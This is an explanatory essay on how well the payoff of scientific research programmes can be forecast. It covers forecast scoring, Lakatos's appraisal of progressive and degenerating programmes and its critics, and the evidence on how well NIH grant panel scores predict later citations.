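# How reliably can we forecast which scientific research programmes will pay off?

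## What is being forecast and how a forecast is scored

A research programme is a series of theories or results that share core assumptions and a plan for extending them, such as Newtonian mechanics or string theory. Programmes on this scale can take decades to succeed or fail. Long before then, foundations have to decide whether to fund them, students whether to pursue doctorates in them, and senior researchers whether to leave them. These decisions involve forecasts, usually based on the programme's recent record, expert opinion, or its similarity to a past success.

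Philosophers of science have argued for half a century about what a research programme's record shows. Statistical studies of science compare grant panels' scores with what the grants later produced, and psychologists run tournaments in which people assign probabilities to future events. The question also matters for alignment theory agendas, the mathematical and conceptual research programmes meant to make advanced AI systems do what people intend, because people use the same kinds of evidence to decide which agendas to fund, join or drop.

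### Appraisal, forecast and advice

Suppose a foundation has funded a small group of mathematicians for five years to develop a theory, and the group asks for five more. The group has proved some theorems, and a few outsiders have started to cite the work, but nobody has used it for anything. The foundation has to decide whether to keep funding the group.

A forecast is a probability that something specific will happen later. When asked whether a programme will pay off, people tend to give an appraisal, which is a verdict on the programme to date, such as that the theorems are deep or that the last two years produced little. Advice is a recommendation about what to do. It requires a forecast and also information that a forecast doesn't contain, such as the price, the value of success and what happens if the foundation says no.

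The same forecast can lead to different funding decisions. Suppose the five years cost $5 million and the forecast chance of success is 10%. If success would be worth $100 million, the expected return is $10 million and the foundation should pay, but at $20 million the expected return is only $2 million and it shouldn't. If another funder would step in anyway, the foundation's money would achieve almost nothing, however good the theory is.

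The philosopher Imre Lakatos sorted research programmes into "progressive" and "degenerating" ones. His friend and opponent Paul Feyerabend pressed him on what a scientist should do about a degenerating programme. A rule to abandon it would end programmes that would otherwise have recovered, but a rule that lets scientists do whatever they like seems to have no use. Lakatos replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, that his job was to appraise programmes, not to advise scientists or grant agencies. But he also wrote, in a passage cited by *How Can a Taxonomy of Stances Help Clarify Classical Debates* (2017), that journals should refuse papers from people who persist with a degenerating programme and that foundations should refuse them money.

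Neither man supplied the forecast needed to get from "this programme has stagnated" to "stop funding it". That inference is sound only if stagnant programmes rarely recover within a period the funder cares about, which is an empirical claim that somebody has to check.

### Three kinds of payoff

A forecast also needs a specific outcome, and "the programme pays off" can mean several things. It can mean that the theory proves true. Nobody can look up the truth on a given date, so in practice the outcome is acceptance, which *How Can a Taxonomy of Stances Help Clarify Classical Debates* defines as a community's taking a theory to be the best available description of its domain. Payoff can also mean uptake, where other researchers find the theory worth developing and work on it, or use, where someone relies on the theory to get a practical job done.

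The paper treats acceptance, pursuit and use as logically independent, and its examples support this. Around 1400, astronomers accepted one model of the planets but calculated planetary positions with more complex models that they did not accept. Electrical engineers still use Ohm's law because it is simpler than Maxwell's equations. Physicists pursue string theories that they neither accept nor use.

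The vortex atom is a sharper case because the programme failed as physics but led to useful mathematics. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are knotted tubes of swirling ether, a fluid which physicists then believed filled all of space. Different knots would be different chemical elements. The hypothesis was wrong. It lasted no more than 30 years, and Thomson had given up on it by 1890, according to *On Vortex Atoms*, an entry in nLab, an online reference for mathematics and physics. But the idea so interested his colleague Peter Guthrie Tait that he began to study the mathematics of knots. According to Lomonaco's *The Modern Legacies of Thomson's Atomic Vortex Theory in Classical Electrodynamics*, this work started knot theory. Mathematicians and scientists have since applied knot theory to quantum mechanics and genetics.

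A sceptic who said in 1867 that the vortex atom theory was false was right, but so was an enthusiast who said that other people would build on it, if the programme gets credit for knot theory, a branch of mathematics that survived after the physics was abandoned. One can reasonably argue that knot theory is a different programme with a different core, in which case the vortex atom simply failed. Forecasters must settle what counts as part of the programme beforehand, because afterwards each side will choose the boundary that favours its own forecast.

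### Dates, outcomes and citations

The forecast "This line of work will prove fruitful" can never turn out wrong, because it has no deadline. If nothing has come of the work by 2031, something still might by 2051. Feyerabend similarly objected that Lakatos's standards for judging research programmes have no practical force without a time limit.

Vagueness of this sort makes much of the historical evidence unusable. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, describes a search for old forecasts made at least ten years ahead that someone could now mark right or wrong. Some were clear enough, such as a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Others were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 forecast of a central data store "with wide access" sometime between 1971 and 1991, where wide access could mean thousands of people or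 billions. Few of the forecasters stated how confident they were, so it is hard to tell how well they did. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence but badly if they claimed 90%.

For the foundation and its mathematicians, one forecast might be a 30% chance that by 31 December 2031 at least three groups outside the present collaboration will have published results that depend on the theory's central definitions. A separate forecast would cover use, perhaps at 3%. Both probabilities could be poor estimates, but they could be scored against the outcomes.

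Some funders write forecasts down this way. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, asks its staff to attach dated probabilities to grants. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 of these, of which staff had marked 743 true or false. Many are about near-term, concrete outcomes, such as whether the grantee will hire analysts within three months, whether a trusted expert will rate the work "very good" after two years, or whether Open Philanthropy will want to renew the grant. About half cover two years or less, and only 13% cover four years or more. These outcomes are sensible for a grantmaker to track, but they are mostly not payoffs in any of the three senses, so a good record on them is weak evidence of skill at judging whether a theory will matter. Results still come slowly. When GiveWell, which evaluates and funds charities, reviewed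 the 660 grant forecasts it had made between 2021 and 2023, only 198 had results.

People who study science want outcomes for thousands of projects at once, so they mostly use citations, which are public, dated and easy to count. Clancy, in *Do Academic Citations Measure the Impact of New Ideas?*, notes that a huge quantity of research on how science works relies on them. But citations are a noisy measure of uptake. A paper can collect them from people who think it mistaken, and University of Chicago Magazine's *A new model reveals forgotten influencers and “sleeping beauties” of science* describes citation counts as subject to biases and politics. Citations also undercount the influence of the best work in particular, because researchers stop citing an idea's source once the idea becomes common knowledge, as Physics World's *‘Hidden’ citations conceal the true impact of scientific research*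 (2024) reports. A geneticist who studies knotted DNA, for example, has little reason to cite Thomson. So when a study finds that some judgment "predicts impact", it has usually shown only that the judgment predicts citations over a few years, which is still useful to know.

### Scoring the forecast

Once the outcome and date are set, a forecaster naturally starts with the base rate, which is the share of comparable programmes that paid off. These comparable programmes are called the reference class. The mathematicians' theory belongs to the class of all theory programmes the foundation has funded, the smaller class of those with no application after five years, and the class of programmes whose leaders had already done celebrated work. Each class may have a different base rate, and the forecaster must use judgment to choose one because calculation alone can't determine which is right.

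A forecaster can have two separate skills, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the things they give a 20% chance happen. Discrimination is the ability to rank eventual successes above eventual failures. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), which medical researchers use to judge risk scores. For research programmes, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half (adapted from the definition for patients in *Perioperative risk scores*). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Accuracy of automated computer-aided risk scoring systems* gives a rule of thumb that an AUC under 0.7 is poor and one over 0.8 is good.

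The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. For each forecast, take the gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over all $n$ forecasts:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and saying 50% every time earns exactly 0.25.

Suppose three forecasters assess ten programmes, one of which pays off. Forecaster A knows only the base rate and gives each programme 10%. Forecaster B can identify the winner but gives poorly calibrated probabilities, with 60% for the programme that succeeds and 40% for each of the others. Forecaster C gives all ten 0%.

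| Forecaster | The success | Each of the nine failures | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| B | 60% | 40% | 1 | 0.16 |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.10 |

A's score is one squared miss of 0.81 plus nine of 0.01, divided by ten, which is 0.09. B misses by 0.4 every time, so B's score is 0.16, the worst Brier score of the three. Yet only B's forecasts would help a funder with money for a single programme, because A and C each give all ten the same probability.

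The Brier score splits into parts that show what went wrong. It equals $b(1-b)$, where $b$ is the base rate, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for resolution, which is how far the success rate among forecasts of the same probability departs from the base rate. With one success in ten, $b(1-b)$ is 0.09. A has no penalty and no credit. B gets the largest possible credit, 0.09, but a miscalibration penalty of 0.16, because the single 60% forecast came true and the 40% forecasts never did. A funder who had watched B for years could learn to read 60% as "yes" and 40% as "no", but could not correct A's forecasts this way because they contain no information beyond the base rate.

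Brier scores from sets of questions with different base rates are not comparable. Open Philanthropy's overall score was 0.217, which Prieto fairly describes as somewhat better than chance, since about half of the predictions came true and the benchmark was therefore 0.25. On the ten programmes above, where the benchmark is 0.09, the same score would be much worse than chance. Prieto also gives the resolution, 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, which leaves a miscalibration penalty of only about 0.004. The staff's probabilities were therefore close to the observed frequencies overall, but did little to separate the predictions that came true from those that didn't. The exception to the good calibration was predictions made with over 90% confidence, which came true only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of them. All these figures carry the caveat that the person who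 made a prediction usually also marked it.

Small numbers are a worse problem for research programmes than for grant milestones. Suppose each of the ten programmes had an independent 10% chance of success, so that A's forecasts were as good as possible. There is a 35% chance that none succeeds, giving A a score of 0.01, a 39% chance that exactly one does, giving 0.09, and a 19% chance that two do, giving 0.17. Across these outcomes, luck alone changes the score by a factor of 17. AUC is no less vulnerable to luck. If one of the ten programmes succeeds, someone who ranks them at random has a 10% chance of a perfect AUC.

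*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) algebraically separates luck from skill in a forecaster's score. One term depends on how the events happened to turn out, and another on the distance between the stated and true probabilities. Luck dominates until there are many questions, and even longer contests are noisy. In the tournaments that *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) analyses, a forecaster whose probabilities are typically off by 15 percentage points has only about a 75% chance of beating one who is typically off by 20. Few people have made enough dated forecasts about research programmes for their scores to show who is more skilled.

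### Unequal payoffs

All of these scores count every success equally, but some research successes are more valuable than others, and accounting for this can reverse a ranking of forecasters.

A forecaster can be right about more programmes than another and still earn a funder less. In a hypothetical set of a hundred programmes, each costing one unit, ninety fail, nine return one unit each and one returns 200. A careful forecaster who backs only the nine modest successes is right about 99 of the hundred, but the funder spends nine units and gets nine back. A looser forecaster who backs nineteen failures and the programme that returns 200 is right about only 72, and the funder spends twenty units and gets 200 back.

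Taleb (2019) argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that a good record on yes-or-no questions need not bring good results, and under some distributions may even be a sign of worse ones. A yes-or-no question might count any payoff above some threshold $K$ as a success. If payoffs are thin-tailed, as heights are, then for a high threshold the average success is worth little more than $K$, and counting successes is nearly as good as adding up their value. If payoffs follow a power law with exponent $\alpha$, the average success is worth $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ times $K$. That multiple is 1.5 at $\alpha = 3$ but about 7.7 at $\alpha = 1.15$, a value Taleb uses for illustration, where a few enormous successes account for most of the average.

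Taleb's examples come from finance, insurance and product sales, and the paper gives no estimate of $\alpha$ for scientific research. The nearest comparison is venture capital, where Taleb notes that a very low probability of success can still justify the investment. A foundation whose programmes pay off in this way should want to know how well its advisers forecast the two or three that turned out to matter most, but two or three cases are far too few to score the advisers on.

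## Lakatos's test of progressive and degenerating programmes

Most people judge a research programme by whether its recent record shows progress, and few start from a base rate. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, turned this way of judging into an explicit test. A programme passes if it keeps making new predictions and some of them come true. Lakatos called programmes that fail "degenerating", but forecasting from this that they will come to nothing requires a further assumption.

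### Hard core, protective belt and positive heuristic

Lakatos started from a problem in the work of Karl Popper. Popper thought that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it, and that scientists should drop a theory once an observation does, but scientists often don't. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, and they kept the theory. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) therefore distinguished refuting a theory from rejecting it. He argued that even if Mercury's orbit refuted Newton's theory, only Einstein's theory gave astronomers a reason to reject it.

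Logic allows this. Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation do not tell anyone what they will see in the night sky. An astronomer also has to assume the positions, masses and speeds of the bodies involved, and something about how light travels. Call the laws $H$, the other assumptions $A$ and the predicted observation $O$:

$$(H \wedge A) \rightarrow O, \qquad \neg O, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg(H \wedge A)$$

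A failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but not which one. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), a posthumous collection of his papers, Lakatos called the assumptions that a programme's members refuse to give up its "hard core" and those they are willing to change its "protective belt". Newtonians treated the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation as their hard core. When a planet strayed from its calculated path, they checked their assumptions about the atmosphere or looked for an unknown planet that was pulling on it. They found Neptune in 1846 by looking for such a planet.

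Members of a programme also share a rough plan for changing the belt, which Lakatos called the positive heuristic. By Lakatos's account, Newton began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed, point-like sun. Newton's third law ruled this out, so he let both bodies revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with balls, set the balls spinning, let the planets pull on one another and finally allowed them to bulge. Newton knew that each early model was false and roughly what would replace it. He made most of the changes to solve problems in the theory, without waiting for observations to contradict the model.

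Lakatos's account has weaknesses that matter when judging a live programme. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal*, follows the philosopher Alan Musgrave in doubting that scientists protect a hard core by decree. Some Newtonians did propose changing the law of gravitation. Allan suggests that the law survived because its inverse-square form made geometric sense, as the similar laws for light and radiant heat did, and because a patched version would have explained less. He also argues, as Lakatos admitted, that historians often identify a programme's core and plan only in hindsight. For example, William Prout proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, but Lakatos concedes that Prout never set out the "Proutian programme" that Lakatos credits to him. Two people judging a young programme today may therefore disagree about what its core is,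 and so about whether a change develops the programme or abandons it.

### Theoretical and empirical progress

The test applies to a series of theories that share a hard core and differ in their protective belts. The series is theoretically progressive if each theory predicts some new fact that its predecessor did not. It is empirically progressive if observation also confirms some of these predictions. Lakatos calls a series progressive if it is both and degenerating otherwise. He wants each step to add a prediction but asks for confirmation only "every now and then", because even a good programme may go through a long run of apparent refutations.

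Halley's comet is one of Lakatos's main examples. When Newton published his theory of gravitation in the 1680s, many people took comets for signs of God's anger, and Kepler had proposed, in a little-known theory, that they moved in straight lines. Newton's theory implied that some comets travel in long ellipses and come back. Edmond Halley worked out an orbit for the comet of 1682 and predicted that it would return around the end of 1758, which it did, after both he and Newton had died. Halley relied on the similar orbits of comets seen in 1531 and 1607 and gave only an approximate date, so Lakatos embellishes the story when he says that Halley calculated the return "to the minute" from a brief stretch of the comet's path. Shortly before the return, Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues calculated how long Jupiter and Saturn would delay the comet, but their date for its closest approach to the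 sun was still off by about a month.

The example still works after the correction. Newton's laws are the hard core, the comet's orbit and the pull of Jupiter and Saturn belong to the protective belt, and adding the pull of further bodies is part of the positive heuristic. The programme made theoretical progress in 1705, when Halley published the prediction, because no rival theory implied that a comet would return at the predicted time. It made empirical progress 53 years later, when the comet returned. Lakatos accepted that logical analysis can show at once whether a theory predicts something new, but that confirmation may take indefinitely long. A funder who has to decide within five years will often be able to apply only the theoretical half of the test.

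Lakatos's standard example of a degenerating programme was Marxism. Early Marxists boldly predicted that the working class would grow poorer in absolute terms and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially developed society. When neither happened, they added explanations, such as a theory of imperialism to account for rising living standards. In Lakatos's view, the programme eventually stopped making new predictions.

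Lakatos's definitions leave much to the user's judgment. A scientist could make any theory "progress" by attaching an unrelated but true prediction to it, such as the date of the next eclipse. Lakatos answered this "tacking paradox" by requiring that an addition connect with the original theory more intimately than by the word "and". He conceded that this brings back a requirement of simplicity, which he had criticised in others for leaving too much to taste.

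### Zahar's amendment and Mercury

Lakatos at first counted a fact as new only if nobody already knew it. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, and astronomers had known this for over fifty years when Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it in 1915. Under Lakatos's rule, Einstein's theory got no credit for explaining the shift, though physicists thought the explanation was strong evidence for it.

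Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed a revised definition of a new fact, which Lakatos accepted in a paper they wrote together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the definition counts a fact as new for a programme if no rival predicts it and, if the fact was already known, the programme's originator did not devise the hard core to explain it. Zahar and Lakatos held that Einstein designed general relativity to solve other problems, so explaining Mercury's orbit was an unintended bonus.

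Einstein wrote in 1907 that he hoped a new theory of gravity would explain Mercury's orbit, and in 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso tested an earlier version of the theory on it. If the amendment depends on what a theorist hoped to explain, Mercury's orbit doesn't clearly qualify. It does qualify if the question is whether the theorist adjusted the theory to fit, because general relativity has no quantity that Einstein could have tuned to match the orbit. The second reading is more useful because an outsider can inspect a theory's adjustable parts more easily than its author's motives.

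The choice of rule can change a verdict, because a young programme can explain old facts early, which earns credit under Zahar's version, but has to wait for surprising new ones under the original rule. Verdicts can also change later. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom implied a formula for the lines in hydrogen's spectrum that Johann Balmer had published decades before. Lakatos argues that this at first looks like an old fact restated. Once Bohr's programme had succeeded elsewhere, physicists could treat the formula as a discovery about the energy levels of electrons, which Balmer had known nothing about. So whether a programme was progressing in a given year may depend on what happened to it later, which a forecaster can't know at the time.

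### Why the verdict is not a forecast

These definitions classify only what a programme has done so far, and Lakatos repeatedly warned against reading more into them. He wrote that young programmes may take decades to produce results, and that scientists should shelter them from established rivals in the meantime. Until 1905, the kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat as the motion of atoms, seemed to lag behind a rival that did without atoms. Einstein and Marian Smoluchowski then used it to explain the jittering of small particles in water. Astronomers searched for almost three centuries before finding, in 1838, the slight yearly shift in the stars that Copernicus's theory required.

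Old programmes can also revive. Prout's rule that atomic weights are whole numbers had obvious exceptions, which he blamed on impure samples. The chemist Jean Stas spent years measuring atomic weights and concluded in 1860 that the rule had no foundation. Half a century later, Frederick Soddy and others discovered that many elements are mixtures of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. Chlorine's weight of about 35.5 is an average of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37. Stas had measured correctly and judged reasonably given what chemists then knew, but his conclusion would have been wrong as a forecast.

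Lakatos said that "the growth of a research programme cannot be predicted", because it may prompt new auxiliary theories that nobody can foresee. He did not think degeneration alone was enough reason to eliminate a programme. For that, a rival had to explain everything the old programme had explained and predict more. Readers still treat his appraisals as forecasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an unfavourable verdict to mean that a programme does not look healthy right now and that "the prospects for a recovery do not look good". The first part describes the programme's record, but the second is a forecast that Lakatos's definitions do not support.

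### Feyerabend's dilemma and Musgrave's reply

Feyerabend asked what should be done with degenerating programmes, and either answer is a problem for Lakatos. If scientists and funders must abandon them, they will lose some that would have recovered, and Lakatos will have ruled out some of the best science, which is the mistake he criticised in Popper. If nobody has to abandon them, his method is hard to tell apart from Feyerabend's "anything goes". Feyerabend compared such a method to a state whose police may call people criminals but can never arrest them.

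Lakatos replied that he offered appraisal, not advice. A scientist may therefore stick with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, provided that they admit its poor record. In his words, "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk." But he also demanded that journals and foundations turn such scientists away, which puts him back on the first horn of the dilemma for anyone whose research needs funding. He allowed that these decisions required common sense and could be disputed. His remark about risk also assumes that scientists know how often degenerating programmes recover, which he never estimated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his surviving letters to Feyerabend contain colourful threats to demolish him but no answer to the dilemma.

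In his 1976 essay "Method or Madness?", Musgrave tried to give advice to the scientific community while leaving individuals free. He argued that the community should put more effort into progressive programmes than into degenerating ones, and that it would be unreasonable for everyone to stay with a degenerating programme or for everyone to shun a progressive one. A few stubborn people may still work on a degenerating programme, and they can develop it if it recovers.

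This escapes the dilemma as Feyerabend posed it, because a community can act on a verdict without killing anything. But it does not settle how many people should work on each programme. Suppose that a progressive programme has a 40% chance of being workable at all and a degenerating one has a 10% chance. Suppose also that each group that joins a workable programme has an independent 30% chance of making it pay off, and that the two payoffs are worth the same. If $v$ is the chance that the programme is workable, the $n$th group to join it raises its chance of success by

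$$v \times 0.3 \times 0.7^{\,n-1}$$

The first group on the progressive programme adds 12 percentage points, the second adds 8.4 and the fifth only 2.9. The first group on the degenerating programme adds 3 points, so the fifth group should go there. If the degenerating programme has only a 2% chance of being workable, its first group adds 0.6 points, and the community should put nine groups on the progressive programme before sending any to the degenerating one. Musgrave's rule permits both allocations. To choose between them, the community needs an estimate of how often degenerating programmes recover, which Lakatos did not have.

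The second horn of Feyerabend's dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a verdict can guide people without compelling them. Lenders, for example, use credit records because borrowers with bad records have defaulted more often. Lakatos's labels could guide funders in the same way if someone showed that degenerating programmes go on to succeed less often than progressive ones. Until then, Feyerabend's complaint stands, but because evidence is missing rather than as a matter of logic. Musgrave seems to accept that his reply did not settle the matter, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article he co-wrote mentions it and still calls the dilemma "very much, an open problem".

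### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, considered the problem from the individual scientist's point of view. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he gave separate rules for accepting a theory and for pursuing it. Scientists should accept the theory with the best overall record of solving problems. They may reasonably pursue another theory that is solving problems faster, even if it has solved far fewer in total.

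The distinction removes much of the apparent irrationality that troubled Lakatos, since a scientist can work on a theory that is unproven or has run into serious problems without claiming it is true. But Laudan's rule for pursuit treats recent speed as a reason to join a programme, which makes sense only if fast programmes tend to stay fast, and he did not test whether they do. They may slow down, because people who start a programme usually take the easy problems first.

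Later philosophers have looked beyond a theory's record for reasons to pursue it. In 2008 Daniel McKaughan revived Charles Sanders Peirce's argument that an unlikely hypothesis may deserve to be tried first if it is cheap to test. Rune Nyrup argued in 2015 that when a hypothesis would explain a great deal if it were true, this is a reason to investigate it rather than to believe it. On these accounts, a programme with a 5% chance of success can be more worth pursuing than one with a 50% chance. They include the cost of the research and the value of success, which a funder needs to consider and Lakatos's appraisal omits, but the funder still has to estimate the probability of success.

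### The IQ debate as a failed forecast

The best-documented case of a Lakatosian verdict that later events overturned involved Lakatos himself. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active collaboration and encouragement, published an appraisal of two research programmes on intelligence tests. Environmentalists attributed differences between groups' average scores to the groups' circumstances, while hereditarians attributed them to inheritance. Urbach judged the environmentalist programme to be degenerating compared with the hereditarian one.

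Thirteen years later, James Flynn published evidence of massive gains in IQ scores in fourteen countries. Heredity could not explain the gains, because the higher-scoring groups were the children and grandchildren of the lower-scoring ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this put the supposedly degenerate programme in the lead and was "at least a bit embarrassing" for Lakatos's method.

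Flynn's later findings count against Urbach's 1974 verdict as a forecast, but not necessarily as an appraisal. If environmentalists had made few successful new predictions by then, the appraisal was accurate, and Lakatos's theory explicitly allows for later reversals. As a forecast that the environmentalist programme would stay behind, the verdict failed soon enough to matter to a funder or a young researcher. A student who relied on it to choose a field in 1974 would have been in mid-career when the reversal came.

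The case also shows that a programme's standing can change without any change in its own output, because Lakatos's appraisals compare programmes. The encyclopedia does not claim that environmentalists had predicted Flynn's gains. They benefited because their rival could not explain such a large effect, and a strict reader of Lakatos's original definition might not count that as a success for them. Zahar's version could, if the environmentalists' theory implied gains of this sort and they had not devised it to explain them. A programme that looks hopeless can therefore recover when its competitor runs into trouble, and an appraiser who studies only the first programme's publications will not see this coming.

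A single reversal can't show how often such verdicts fail. People remember this one partly because the founder of the method took part in it. It is also unusual because Urbach judged a dispute that was still going on. Many of Lakatos's own examples, including Newton, Prout and Bohr, were programmes whose outcomes he already knew, so classifying them correctly doesn't show that his rule can predict. Measuring its accuracy would require applying it to a fair sample of programmes, using only what scientists knew at the time, and then checking how each turned out.

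### The "whiff of inductivism"

Lakatos saw that his kind of appraisal needed a link between success and truth, though he raised the point against Popper. Under Popper's rules for the game of science, scientists propose bold theories, test them severely and prefer those that survive. Popper also said that science aims at truth, but he gave no reason to think that following the rules brings anyone closer to it. Lakatos urged him to add a "whiff of 'inductivism'", a principle that success in the game is a fallible sign of getting nearer the truth. He compared such successes to the birds above Columbus's ship, which suggested that land might be near.

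The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lakatos needs the same principle for his own method. Without it, calling a programme progressive means only that it has scored well and implies nothing about whether its theories are true. Lakatos admitted in a footnote that nobody can refute his principle, because nobody can check how close a theory is to the whole truth, whereas Columbus's sailors could easily have found out that they were wrong about the land.

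Accepting Lakatos's principle isn't enough to forecast payoff. A programme might be close to the truth but have nothing left that its members know how to calculate. A false theory can also keep succeeding for a long time, as Newton's did, and Lakatos thought that probably every scientific theory so far was false. A funder needs a simpler assumption, that programmes which have recently made confirmed new predictions are more likely than others to pay off by a given date. This assumption isn't about truth, and it could be refuted by historical records, whereas Lakatos's principle could not.

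A funder also needs to know how much more common progressive records are among programmes that pay off than among those that don't. Suppose that 10% of comparable programmes pay off, and that progressive records are three times as common among them. Then a programme with a progressive record has a 25% chance of paying off. If such records are equally common in both groups, its chance is still 10%, and the test doesn't help the funder. Lakatos's example of the birds suggests that the ratio is above one, but a ratio of 1.1 would raise the chance only to about 11%, while a ratio of 10 would raise it to about 53%.

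### Programmes with nothing to observe

A mathematical programme can't predict a comet. Lakatos regarded himself as primarily a philosopher of mathematics, and his first major work in Britain, *Proofs and Refutations*, describes how mathematics grows without the help of observations. It is an imaginary classroom dialogue about a conjecture of Leonhard Euler's that for any polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, the numbers of vertices, edges and faces satisfy

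$$V - E + F = 2$$

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, so vertices minus edges plus faces gives 2. The teacher presents Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof that every polyhedron gives 2, and the students produce counterexamples. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. A solid picture frame gives 0.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the class's response depends on what a counterexample contradicts. If it contradicts the conclusion but none of the proof's stated steps, the proof must contain a hidden assumption, and the students look for it. If it contradicts a step but not the conclusion, they replace the step. If it contradicts both, they can make the faulty step a condition of the theorem, for example by restricting the theorem to polyhedra without holes or tunnels.

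That last move is safe, but it makes the theorem cover fewer solids. Taken to the extreme, it reduces the theorem to the claim that the formula holds for all polyhedra for which it holds. It also excludes some solids that satisfy the formula. A cube with a square hole drilled through it, leaving two ring-shaped faces, has a tunnel and still gives 2. The better response is to look for a relationship among vertices, edges and faces that covers the counterexamples as well. Lakatos later drew a similar distinction in physics between repairs that only protect a claim from a known counterexample and repairs that reveal something about cases nobody had been worrying about.

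Lakatos applied a related standard to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to show how evidence can partly confirm scientific theories. Each problem Carnap tackled raised sub-problems, which raised more. He and his followers solved many of them, so the work looked busy and successful to them, but it ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from urns. Lakatos accepted that a programme might solve a different problem from the one it began with, if the new problem was at least as interesting. He called a shift degenerating when the new problems were less interesting than the original, and in the extreme case when a programme solved only problems it had created.

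People can apply this standard to any conceptual programme, including most alignment theory agendas, but the verdict depends heavily on what the judge finds interesting. By 1890 Thomson had given up the vortex atom, and Tait's work on classifying knots could easily have looked like a leftover problem from a failed theory. An appraiser could sensibly have called that work degenerating by Lakatos's standard, yet it became a lasting branch of mathematics.

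Michael Hallett looked for a firmer criterion in two 1979 papers titled "Towards a Theory of Mathematical Research Programmes". Drawing on the mathematician David Hilbert, he proposed that solving independent problems should count in mathematics as confirming new predictions does in physics. On this criterion, a programme progresses when it solves problems it was not designed to solve. This is close to Zahar's amendment, and both rest on the idea that a theory earns little credit for an answer built into it.

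Hallett's criterion is easier to turn into a forecast than Carnap's case. The foundation that funds a group of mathematicians could list open problems that outsiders posed before the group began, and ask for the probability that the group's theory will solve one of them by a given date. A success would be hard to fake, but a failure would be less informative, because such solutions are rare and can take decades. Knot theory had produced few by 1890.

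## Grant panels: how well their scores predict later impact

Lakatos never checked his verdicts against a fair sample of later outcomes. Grant agencies can come closer, because they score applications before the research begins and can check years later what the funded projects produced. Most of the evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Its panels judge projects that last a few years and are much smaller than the programmes Lakatos had in mind, and the studies mostly measure payoff in citations. Projects with better scores tend to get more citations, but the link is so weak that two teams with the same data disagreed about whether the scores are much use.

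### How reviews become a percentile score

NIH spends about half of its outside grant money on R01s, grants for a specific project lasting up to five years. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) describes what happened to 39,337 new R01 applications in 2007 and 2008. Each went to a study section, a committee of scientists working in the field, where three members read it closely and gave it preliminary scores. The committee then met to discuss roughly the better-scoring half of its applications. All eligible members then scored each one for overall impact, and NIH averaged their scores.

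A proposal's percentile score is the percentage of applications in its section whose average was at least as good, so a lower number is better. If 20 of a section's 200 applications matched or beat a proposal's average, the proposal is at the 10th percentile. Because the percentile compares proposals only within a section, a harsh committee doesn't put a proposal at a disadvantage, though strong competitors may.

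NIH has separate institutes for cancer, heart disease, mental health and so on, and each funds applications roughly in percentile order until its money runs out. In Lindner and Nakamura's data, the institutes funded about 95% of proposals in the top 10 percentiles, 57% of those between 15 and 20, and 3% of those between 35 and 40. Institute staff can depart from the order, and about 15% of awards went to proposals that would not have been funded on score alone.

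### Better scores, more citations

Li and Agha (2015), reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, followed 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and the patents that cited the grant or its papers. They left out rejected applications because a grant itself helps a researcher publish, so comparing funded and rejected applicants would mix up the panel's foresight with the effect of the money.

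Li and Agha used Poisson regression, which estimates a proportional change in expected output for each extra percentile point:

$$\ln E[\text{output}] = a + b \times \text{score} + \text{controls}$$

With no controls, $b$ for papers was −0.0155, so a score one standard deviation (10.17 points) worse predicts 14.6% fewer papers ($e^{-0.0155 \times 10.17} \approx 0.854$). The researchers then added controls in steps to see how much of this difference came from something other than the panel's judgment of the proposal.

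| Held constant | Papers, for a score one standard deviation worse | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −14.6% | −18.6% |
| Year, study section and institute | −8.8% | −19.6% |
| The above and the applicant's publication record | −7.4% | −15.2% |
| The above and degrees, career stage, past grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | −7.3% | −14.8% |

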